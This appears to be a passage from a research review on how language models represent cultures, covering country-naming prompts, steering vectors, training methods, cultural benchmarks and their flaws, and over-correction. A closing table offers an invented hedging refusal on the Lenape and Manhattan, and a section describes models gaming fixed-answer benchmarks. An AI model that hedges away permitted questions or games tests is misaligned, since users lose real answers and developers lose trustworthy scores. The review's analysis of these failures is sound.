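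These figures probably overstate how much cultural knowledge the models have but don't use. Some questions asked which city the user most likely lives in, for instance Chicago or Istanbul, and "I live in Turkey" reveals the answer. With such context, the smaller Gemma model's score rose from 43% to 100% on the city questions, but only from 75% to 86% on CulturalBench, the quiz about customs. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of similar questions about the user's name. That seems sensible, since a person who writes in Turkish may well live in Berlin.

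But naming the country also made the responses more stereotyped and slightly more alike. The researchers tested this by having the models respond 30 times to each of 24 writing prompts, such as one for a story about a boy and his kite. Prompts that assign an identity generally have this problem.

### Naming the country

The best-known test of explicit prompts is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models, first without naming a country and then with an instruction such as "You are an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan". They placed each set of answers on a two-dimensional map of values alongside the populations of 107 countries and territories, and measured how far the model was from each population.

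Naming the country in the prompt cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer to those of 71% of the populations. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, where GPT-4o's default answers already resembled the population's.

More recent models still have trouble with this. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. The models had to predict the average rating in each society. The differences they predicted between societies were on average less than half as large as the real ones. They were also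 poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about how those norms differ.

When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were close to those they gave for the United States, though not especially close to those of real Americans. Naming another society moves a model away from that default, but often not far enough. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out.

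### Prompts written by software

A better prompt might help, and software can search for one. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' test on five open models. They compared a handwritten prompt, "You are a citizen of [country]", with instructions found by an automatic search. A second language model proposes instructions, and the software tries each one on a set of countries and keeps whichever brings the answers closest to the survey results. The researchers then tested the best instructions on countries that the search had not used.

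The table gives average distances from the human populations, for the search method that worked best.

| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt outperformed the handwritten line on four of the five models. When a very small model proposed the instructions, this advantage disappeared or nearly disappeared on every model except Llama 4.

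The researchers judged the search on the same ten English multiple-choice questions it had optimised for. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map doesn't guarantee appropriate behaviour in a conversation. They work at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, and one use they suggest is helping analysts compare how different nations describe their interests. A better prompt might make those descriptions more accurate, but it would not give the people described a say in them.

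### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a direction that a developer adds to a model's internal activations to shift its answers without retraining. To find where to add one, Veselovsky and colleagues copied activations from a run with one prompt into a run with another, one layer at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the local answer became most likely when they copied activations at a layer between about 23 and 30.

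To make the vector, they ran the model on many questions with a line such as "I live in Turkey", and on the same questions without it. They then subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean activation with context − mean activation without context.

As the model writes, the software replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the averages are (3, 1) with the context and (1, 2) without it, then v is (2, −1). With α = 2, an activation of (0, 5) becomes (4, 3). Because v is an average over many questions, whatever is particular to names or drinks should largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the Turkish context. Other recipes exist. For example, *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its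 vectors from opposing answers to value dilemmas that mention no country.

The next table shows how often Gemma-2-9B chose the local option.

| Culture | Implicit prompt | Steered | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 91% |

Steering raised scores about a quarter as much as naming the country did for France, and about 60% as much for Russia and Bangladesh. A vector made only from questions about people's names worked almost as well on the other questions. But because one of the two options was always American, a vector could succeed by pushing the model away from the American answer. In a harder version with five options from five cultures, the French vector raised the score only from 23% to 31%, while naming France raised it to 86%. The Bangladeshi vector did much better, raising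 the score from 42% to 72%.

The case for steering rests more on open-ended writing. Veselovsky and colleagues report that steered responses were nearly as varied as responses to implicit prompts. Steered responses were also less stereotyped than responses to explicit prompts in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. Only the drop in stereotypes about Americans and the gain in faithfulness for Bengali exceeded the margins of error.

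GPT-4o, the same model that had answered "orange" in Japanese, rated the texts for both stereotyping and faithfulness. No people from these cultures rated them. Implicit prompts scored close to zero for stereotyping, but a story about a kite that could take place anywhere can easily score that low. Veselovsky and colleagues say that a study with people from the cultures should follow.

Their sample outputs are a reason for caution. When asked to describe a traditional dance, the model with the Turkish vector chose the dabke, which it correctly described as a Levantine dance from countries such as Lebanon and Syria. With the Bangladeshi vector, it chose Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India. When asked for a local recipe, it produced a Syrian dip for Turkey and a soup it called Ukrainian for Russia. These are only a few examples, but in each the vector seems to have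 steered the model toward a broad region rather than a particular country. A Bangladeshi user who asked about traditional dance would get a fluent, accurate description of a dance from another culture.

A vector that works on one question may also have a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on another, according to earlier evidence cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tried one fixed vector per country and suggests that a single vector is a poor match for a population's views on several values at once.

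### Steering toward local content

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the direction more precise by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature responds to olives and olive oil and is strong for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, while another responds to tea.

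The researchers ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through the model and identified the features that best predicted the country. For each country, they subtracted the other countries' average profile from its own and steered the model with the difference. They also compared the profiles with the model's responses to prompts that named no country, and about 60% of those responses were closest to the profile of the United States or the United Kingdom.

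They then compared steered responses with responses to prompts that began by naming the user's country, such as "I am from Thailand". Two language models judged the responses, and the researchers counted a disagreement between them as a tie. Steered responses won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%, and they won 53% on the rarity of their cultural details and lost 17%. Combining steering with naming the country won 55% on faithfulness against naming the country alone.

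The averages combine very different results for different countries. For Thailand, steering won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost three. For Egypt, it won five and lost 11, but when the researchers also named the country in the prompt, it won 13 and lost five. They don't know why, but they suggest that the vector may carry Egyptian content without being enough on its own to identify Egypt to the model.

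Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models often have unusual cultural knowledge and need better ways to retrieve it. Their results support this for countries such as Thailand and India, but the size of steering's advantage is doubtful. For each country, they chose the weakest steering that scored higher than the country-name prompt, which biases the comparison towards steering. Rare details may also be false, since a model can invent a village festival that no judge has heard of.

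The list of countries was also narrow. It included only countries with at least 500 statements in an existing collection. The list has no country in sub-Saharan Africa or South America, but it has separate entries for England, Scotland and the United Kingdom. Roughly half of the statements came from GPT-4.1.

### Reconciling answers in different languages

If a model answers the same question differently in two languages, one answer may be able to correct the other. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) turns this idea into a training method for Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike prompting or steering, the method changes the model's weights, but the model itself generates the cultural answers used for training.

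The method prompts the model with each question several times in English and several times in the local language. It then measures how similar in meaning the answers are within each language. The software takes the most typical answer from the more consistent language and translates it into the other. The model then learns to criticise its own weaker answer and replace it with the translated one.

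On BLEnD, the test of everyday facts, the average score for questions in English rose from 53.6 to 58.9, with gains in all 16 regions. Choosing the winning language at random still gave a gain of about two points, so some of the improvement came from practice at criticising and correcting answers. For questions in local languages, scores fell in nine of the 14 regions where the local language isn't English. Ethiopia's score in Amharic fell from 4.2 to 1.7.

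Soegeng and colleagues blame a lack of data for the losses in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese, which together made up a tiny part of the training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score in Chinese fell by more than four points despite 739 examples in that language.

About 80% of the cultural training examples were in local languages. Under the method's rule, this means that the method had usually chosen the English answer and was training the model to replace its local-language answer with a translation of the English one. The researchers had hypothesised the opposite, that local languages hold cultural knowledge the model fails to retrieve in English. Consistency measures only whether answers agree, so a model that always answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are is perfectly consistent, even if that is wrong for Japan.

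### The user has to know to ask

A user in Istanbul who writes in Turkish has no obvious reason to add "I live in Turkey", so she gets the implicit version of the model. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 2,156 questions in 12 languages. The answers depended on the place, as with questions about laws and dates, but the questions did not name one. The models leaned toward answers for the United States even in languages other than English, and those with instruction training, a common form of post-training, leaned further than the pretrained models they came from. The problem is worse for knowledge the user has never heard of, such as the African theory that the chatbots in McKenna and Tshuma's study left out of their answers on development.

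Developers can do some of this work for users with standing instructions. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations with small clues about the user's country, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac, and then asked about a picture of a thermometer or a price tag. The best models named the right country about 80% of the time with one clue and nearly always with two, but they used that country's units of measurement much less often. Instructions to work out the user's background before answering nearly closed this gap in the larger models, but it remained in the smaller ones.

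This fix takes little effort, but units are an easy case because nearly everyone in France uses Celsius. French people disagree about how to raise children or mourn the dead. A model that guesses someone's background from a shop and then adjusts its advice on marriage could easily end up stereotyping them.

### Language and country are poor proxies

The language of a question doesn't reliably indicate the user's culture, because many cultures can share one language and, as Tao and colleagues point out, many people have to write in English at work. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared changing the prompt's language with naming a cultural perspective across ten models. Naming a perspective improved the match with survey answers more, and doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in English.

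The effect of prompt language also differs between companies' models. According to *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), prompts in a country's own language made Claude's advice on personal dilemmas more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but made no difference to GPT-5.4's. Eriksson and colleagues found that prompting in local languages only modestly improved models' predictions of everyday norms. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the four models reproduced that difference, whether prompted in Arabic or English.

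The language of a prompt can change important advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged the same description of depression to be more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English. People show a similar pattern, so the models may have learned a real cultural difference. But a bilingual user could get different advice about the same illness depending on which language she writes in.

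Countries are a poor proxy for culture too. If a Lenape user writes "I live in the United States", that would probably push a model toward the story in which the Dutch bought Manhattan. A Kurdish user in Diyarbakır who writes "I live in Turkey" may get Turkish names and customs instead of Kurdish ones. Researchers could make finer distinctions. *YaPO* (2026) tests learned steering vectors on 15 cultural contexts, some of which share a language. Khanuja and colleagues say their method would work for any group with enough data, but the groups that a country label hides are often the ones with the least data.

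### What a prompt cannot call up

Prompts and steering can only draw on what a model has already learned. Steering may work well for Thailand because the model learned a good deal about the country but rarely used it. Prompts and steering cannot recover a people's knowledge if it was never in the training data. These cases are hard to tell apart from a model's answers, since a wrong answer can come from missing knowledge or a bad prompt. If a model fails when the prompt names the people, when the prompt is in their language, and when a developer steers the activations, missing knowledge becomes the more likely explanation.

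A model will usually write something even when it knows little about a culture. If most of what it learned about a people came from missionaries and travel writers, prompting or steering it more strongly toward that people's culture will bring out more of what those writers said. The answer may sound more local and so be harder for an outsider to doubt.

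## What evaluation criteria measure and what they miss

Developers are outsiders to most of the cultures their models describe, so they struggle to tell a good answer from one that merely sounds local. They rely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They tend to release whichever version of a model scores best, so a flaw in a benchmark can end up in the model.

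### Facts about everyday life

Wikipedia rarely covers what people eat for breakfast or play at school. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests such knowledge with 500 questions, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each of 16 countries and regions, including Assam, West Java and North Korea, answered every question. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches anything one of the five wrote. The 16 models in the original study, all now old, averaged 79% on the United States in English and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic.

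Accepting any of the five people's answers sensibly allows for some disagreement, since on average only about three of them agreed on the most common answer. But a group of five can miss true answers. If one person in ten would name a particular snack, and each of the five gives one answer, the chance that none of them names it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A model that names it then gets no credit for a true answer. Participants could give up to three answers, which lowers the risk. It is very unlikely that any of the five people for the United States was Lenape.

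The multiple-choice version leaves less room for disagreement because only the most popular answer counts as correct. Myung and colleagues also dropped any question on which every answer got only one vote. This makes scoring easier, but it removes some of the questions on which people from the same place differ most.

The score also doesn't show how a model arrived at an answer. When people examined a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers, they judged 48% of those about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. Asked about food in West Java, GPT-4 kept answering "seblak", a famous local dish. The same habit would have produced a correct answer to a question about a famous local dish.

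### Judgements of manners

NormAd contains about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries, including one in which Elena texts her British friend Tom before a visit. The model has to judge whether the behaviour in each story is acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. *NormAd* (2024) reports that one version of OLMo-7B, a small open model, had an F1 score of 46 when the prompt named the country, 56 when it also gave the value at stake, and 74 when it stated the rule itself. GPT-3.5 scored only 36 even with the rule in the prompt. A low score can therefore mean that a model doesn't know a custom or that it can't apply one.

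A high score also doesn't show that a model recognises regional differences. The answer key gives only one verdict per story, so it can't record any disagreement between hosts in Kerala and Punjab about a guest who passes the salt with her left hand.

Vague answers can also pass as accurate. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and people from China, India, Iran and the United States to identify the social norms raised by the plots of 80 films from those countries. Other people from the same countries then rated the model's norms about as accurate as the human ones but slightly less specific to the culture. A norm against cheating on one's spouse, for example, would count as accurate in all four countries, but a reader would learn little about any of them from it.

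### Tests for stereotypes

*BBQ* (2021) introduced 58,492 questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. In an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall, while their grandson asks for one at the front. The model is asked which of them was hearing impaired, and the options are the grandson, the 72-year-old and "not enough information". Here the last is correct. Other versions of each question add a detail that settles the answer. For example, if the text said that the grandson could only hear from the front, a model that still chose the 72-year-old would be letting a stereotype override the evidence.

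The bias score ignores the "not enough information" answers and measures which way the rest lean:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name someone) − 1.

For questions without enough information to answer, researchers multiply the model's lean toward the stereotype by the share of questions it got wrong. Suppose a model gets 100 such questions, answers "not enough information" to 80, follows the stereotype on 15 and goes against it on 5. Its lean is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and it got 20 of the 100 questions wrong, so its bias score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

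A model could get a perfect score on these questions by never naming anyone, so BBQ can show that a model avoids stereotypes but not that it has any knowledge of the people concerned. BBQ's coverage is also American. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's nine categories as relevant to the United States, and caste is not among them. Nationality and religion together make up about 7% of BBQ's questions, according to the counts in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024).

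### How a survey score works

The other common test compares a model's answers with responses to a national survey such as the World Values Survey. A typical question is how important interesting work is to the average Chinese person, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Researchers first work out what share of the population chose each option. *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of models with Asian public opinion, does this by giving some respondents more weight than others so that the sample better reflects the public (*Mind the Gap* (2026) then compares the result with the model's own probabilities for the same options). Call the human shares *p*, the model's probabilities *q*, and the halfway point between them *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2. The distance between the two is

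d = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)),

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. *CultureBank* subtracts this distance from 1 and averages the result over questions and countries to get a similarity score.

Some studies compare averages instead, which can hide a complete mismatch. Suppose half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. Model A always answers 3, and Model B gives each option the same probability. Both models match the population's average of 3.

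| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Similarity to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3 | |
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3 | 0.37 |

All three averages are 3, so both models would get a perfect score if only averages were compared. But Model A gives an answer that nobody in the population gave. Wherever *p* or *q* is above zero, that value is exactly twice *m*, so every logarithm equals 1, the distance is 1 and the similarity is 0. If the question were about whether religion should guide the law, Model A would describe a moderate consensus in an evenly divided country. Tao and colleagues' map of values represents each population as a single point, so it misses such divisions too.

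Comparing distributions has drawbacks too. Model B does better than Model A by answering at random. The distance also ignores the order of the options, so if everyone in a country answers 1, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 5 both score zero. A model that gives 1 and 5 equal probability would match the divided population perfectly, but a user who asks once sees only one answer and doesn't learn that the population is divided.

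### How stable the survey scores are

Both methods assume that a model has something like an opinion to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such studies. *Stability* means that a model's apparent values stay the same when only the format of the question changes. *Extrapolation* means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Steerability* means that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a particular culture would. They ran the tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

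Researchers tested the stability of models' answers using 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, had the models reply with either an option's number or its full text. These changes didn't alter what the questions meant, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

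That threshold is easy to exceed, however. With four options, adjacent answers are 0.33 apart, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. National results vary little because each one combines many people, whereas a model that picks one option can only move in whole steps. The finding is still a good reason not to conclude from one questionnaire that a model is closer to France than to Germany.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues looked for values in hiring decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. The researchers varied whether the model compared two letters or rated them separately, whether it had to explain itself first, how many points the scale had, and whether it played a hiring manager,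 a job applicant or a career coach. Testing these four changes on each of the six dimensions gave 24 results, 14 of them statistically significant. Not all the changes are trivial, since an applicant and a manager may reasonably want different things from a letter.

To test extrapolation, the researchers had the models answer a 24-question survey on Hofstede's dimensions on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the dimensions. When they used few dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. Survey data from people gave the same result. Judging any culture or model by a few dimensions is therefore a mistake. The models' results are harder to interpret because each model answered for a different 13 countries, so some groups may reflect which model answered.

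To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, the distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the distance between two countries' answers. When software optimised the prompt on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. Even the closest model had ratios of 5.66 with the original prompt and 1.38 with the optimised one. By this measure, people from another country represent a population better than a model told to imitate it does. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages. If a country's average falls midway between two options, the nearest answer a model can give is still off by 0.17.

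Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The earlier researchers had forced the model to choose between saving people in different countries. When Khan and colleagues used a scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added "no preference", it chose that for every pair. It is unclear which result to believe, because post-training may have taught the model to sound neutral, or the forced choice may have produced a preference that would not otherwise affect its answers. The same doubt applies to the forced choices between places in *The silicon gaze*.

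Khan and colleagues think such tests have some value. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and invite others to try to show that their results don't hold.

All five models date from early 2025 or earlier. Eriksson and colleagues' work on GPT-5.4 and other 2026 models supports the result on steerability but does not settle whether newer models are more consistent when only the format changes.

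### Translated exams

Many developers test models in other languages with translations of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 English exam questions in 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) reviewed 50 questions from each subject and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions it linked to one culture, 86.5% concerned the West, 1.1% Africa and 0.7% Indigenous peoples. In one subject, the model must judge by "moral standards in the US", so a Yoruba translation would still test knowledge of American moral standards.

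The 28% covers questions about every culture and region, though Singh and colleagues sometimes describe it as questions about Western culture. It gives all subjects equal weight, so the share in the full exam may be different. By subject, the share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics.

A score on the Swahili version therefore depends on how well a model reads Swahili and on how much it knows about the United States. A developer could raise the score by teaching the model more American law. A low score might also reflect a poor translation, since the human reviewers changed 37% of the machine translations they checked.

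The choice of questions also affected which models looked best. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then again on only the culturally sensitive questions and on only the others. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, the sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 changes in rank per language, and the others produced 3.4. Culture may not explain the whole difference. The other questions make up 72% of the sample, so they were bound to give a similar ranking, and the sensitive set is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier.

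Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two sets of scores separately. This would stop knowledge of American history from inflating a model's Swahili score, but it wouldn't show whether the model can answer questions about what Swahili speakers know, because somebody still has to write those questions.

### What anthropologists would change

Anthropologists have long objected to treating culture as a list of facts. Clifford Geertz used the term *thick description* for an account that includes what an act means to those involved, as well as what an observer can see. He borrowed the example of a wink from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description records that one eye closed, while a thick one explains whether the person was flirting, sharing a secret or making fun of someone. Similarly, NormAd can record that passing salt with the left hand offends an Indian host, but not whether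 the host would mind if a child or a foreigner did it.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply this criticism to 20 benchmarks. They conclude that most prominent ones treat culture as facts to recall or opinions to match, and few look at what people do in a particular situation. They also object to equating countries with cultures, letting a handful of raters stand for a whole people, and treating the majority's view as the right answer. Their verdicts on individual benchmarks are less reliable than their general argument. For instance, they don't list NormAd among the tests that equate countries with cultures, although it sorts its stories by country.

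They want social scientists to help lead every stage and members of each culture to help design the scenarios. Where people disagree, the benchmark would record the dispute and each side's reasons. In the salt example, it might note which hosts would object and why, and a model would score well if its answer reflected that hosts differ. This would be much slower than taking a vote, and without a single right answer it would be harder to say that one model beats another by five points.

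Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture is Everywhere* that tests of ordinary tasks also depend on culture. A Korean email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season, which a rater used to English emails might mark down as padding. The choice of tasks matters too. Mainstream benchmarks often leave out polishing English, though millions of people need help with it because English isn't their first language.

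Even the rating scale can distort comparisons between cultures. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of the scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. If American raters give an answer 4.5 on average and Japanese raters give an equally good one 3.5, a developer who compares the averages will wrongly conclude that the model serves Japanese users worse. Asking each rater to choose between two answers would avoid this particular problem.

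Oh and colleagues want the people affected to decide which tasks matter and what counts as a good answer, and they allow for several standards to be valid at once. They suggest that some concepts, such as hate speech, may need a separate measure for each culture. Separate measures would require more resources, and their scores could not be used to rank models across cultures. Neither their paper nor AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests its proposals experimentally, so the size of these drawbacks is unknown.

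### Grading a model's explanations

*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) tried to capture some of this depth with an automatic test. Ten models judged whether behaviour was acceptable, or advised someone on what to do, and explained their reasoning in a few sentences. GPT-5 graded the explanations.

On NormAd's stories, GPT-5 checked whether an explanation included the norm in the answer key, and the models scored between 0.40 and 0.55. On new scenarios about particular ethnic, religious and regional groups, GPT-5 checked whether the models used that group's norm and not just a broader one, and they scored between 0.39 and 0.58. These low scores are useful because a model that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason is likely to fail on the next case.

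Vo and Koyejo also claim that tests without explanations systematically overestimate models' cultural competence, but their results are mixed. When every type of verdict counted equally, the models' average F1 score was higher with explanations (74) than without (67).

The method can grade about 40,000 explanations and puts all ten models on the same scale. But it relies on another language model, GPT-5, as the judge, and Oh and colleagues warn that such a judge brings its own cultural assumptions. Three trained people checked 400 of the explanations. Their ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-5's, at 0.72 or above, but there were 78 cases of serious disagreement. The scenarios cover as many as 145 countries, far more than three people can know from experience.

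The scoring does not account for disagreement within a culture. Models answer in their own words, but GPT-5 is instructed to accept an explanation only if it matches the recorded norm. A model that correctly says that families differ could therefore fail for being vague.

### Letting the people portrayed judge

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people from the cultures depicted judged AI-generated images. The 37 participants in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wrote prompts for images of their own surroundings, such as Punjabi women outside a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the results individually, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours.

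Participants cared whether images were factually accurate, for example in depicting Colombo's Lotus Tower, but most of their complaints were about other things. A Sri Lankan participant said the images left out post offices and railway stations. An Indian participant objected to a picture of people boating at a gurudwara, a Sikh temple, because nobody does that there. Pakistani participants were tired of seeing only bearded men. A picture of a bearded man contains no factual error, and a fact-checker would have passed the other pictures too.

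Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. One participant in Pakistan worried that pictures of women in traditional clothes made the country look backward. Another replied that the pictures should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. The first then suggested that one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". A vote between the two views would not have produced this proposal, which might satisfy both participants. Qadri and colleagues don't require participants to agree, and they treat the arguments as findings.

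The discussion also showed the limits of insiders' knowledge. A participant described how people in Skardu, in the far north of Pakistan, celebrate the spring festival of Nauroz with egg-breaking contests. Another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If five annotators from Karachi had written a quiz about Pakistan, they would have left Nauroz out.

The workshops took a lot of time and depended on local partners to recruit people and adapt the questions. They produced no score that developers could use to compare two models. Qadri and colleagues do not claim that the findings apply elsewhere. They studied only images and leave open how the method should change for text. Recruitment went through local institutions and professional networks, which may not reach the people Spivak had in mind, although two of the partners had experience with marginalised communities. For these reasons,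 the researchers want workshops to complement quizzes, which remain the better way to check facts like the shape of a tower.

### When the test becomes the training target

Once people aim for a measure, it stops being a good measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A model can raise its score on any test with a fixed answer key without getting better at what the test is meant to measure. It can memorise the most popular snack in 16 places for BLEnD, or learn to reply "not enough information" whenever two people differ in age or nationality. Singh and colleagues warn that developers who optimise their models for translated MMLU could build the benchmark's cultural slant into those models and make that slant the standard for everyone.

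*Position* gives an example from image generation. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO, so the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to some prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's underlying bias remained, and a test that measured only the variety of the pictures would have missed it.

A model that improves on one cultural test may not improve on another. Sahu and colleagues added labels to their training data, which raised the multilingual NormAd score but not the BLEnD score. A developer who looked only at NormAd would have reported that the model had become more culturally aware.

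Developers can make this less likely by keeping the test questions out of the training data, replacing them regularly, and including kinds of question the model has never practised. A workshop is harder to train for because it has no answer key, but developers can't hold one for every version they try. Quizzes could rule out the worst versions, and people from the cultures concerned could then judge the remaining few before release.

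## How corrections overshoot: stereotypes, flattening and refusals

Developers who find that a model's answers ignore a culture usually try to make the answers reflect culture more. *Over-correction* occurs when such a fix creates a new distortion. The invented answers below, all related to the Manhattan deal of 1626, show four kinds of over-correction.

| Failure | Subject of the question | Sample answer |
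|---|---|---|
| Caricature | How the Lenape understood the deal | "The Lenape danced to the heartbeat of Mother Earth, and their elders knew that nobody can own the wind." |
| Flattening | What Lenape people think of it today | "The Lenape regard the deal as a theft and want an apology." |
| Misplaced diversity | Who ran the Dutch West India Company | "Its directors were men and women of African, Asian and European descent." |
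| Refusal or hedging | How the Lenape understood the deal | "Land is a sensitive topic and every culture is different, so please ask a member of the community." |

The caricature reduces a serious disagreement about ownership to sentimental clichés. The flattened answer attributes a single opinion to thousands of people in several communities. The company's directors were Dutch merchants, so an answer that shows them as coming from three continents hides who was colonising whom. The hedge avoids offending anyone but leaves the user with only the Dutch account.

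### Caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature by two measurable properties of the answers a model writes for a group. *Individuation* means the answers differ recognisably from those the model writes for people in general. *Exaggeration* means they overstate what sets the group apart and neglect the topic. Individuation alone is not a fault, because real groups often do answer differently.

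They had GPT-4 write forum comments as 15 kinds of people, including "a nonbinary person" and simply "a person". There were 30 subjects, each in a general and a specific version, and 100 comments for every combination. To measure exaggeration, software converted the comments into vectors and calculated how far they leaned toward words typical of the group and away from words typical of the subject. If *s* is this lean, then

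exaggeration = (s − s_person) / (s_group − s_person),

where s_person comes from comments on the subject by an unspecified person, and s_group from comments by the group when the prompt names no subject. A score of 0 means that the comments read like anyone's, and 1 means that they are as much about identity as comments with no subject at all. If s_person is −0.2, s_group is 0.3 and the comments being tested have a lean of 0.1, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

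Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for caricature. When the subject was computers and electronics, the comments by a "nonbinary person" were mostly about identity. General subjects such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so a user who asks a precise question is probably safer than one who asks for a blog post about family life. The measure misses some stereotypes. For example, the "woman" persona got a low score even though she praised her new vacuum cleaner.

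These results describe one model from 2023, but part of the cause may persist. Most web text doesn't state its author's identity, and when a text mentions a group, an outsider may well have written it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models therefore write like outsiders. The study recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared their free-text answers with those of four models across 16 identities, using 100 answers per identity from each source. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to.

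One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of people who have the identity and those of outsiders imitating them. They used six measures, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for nonbinary people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

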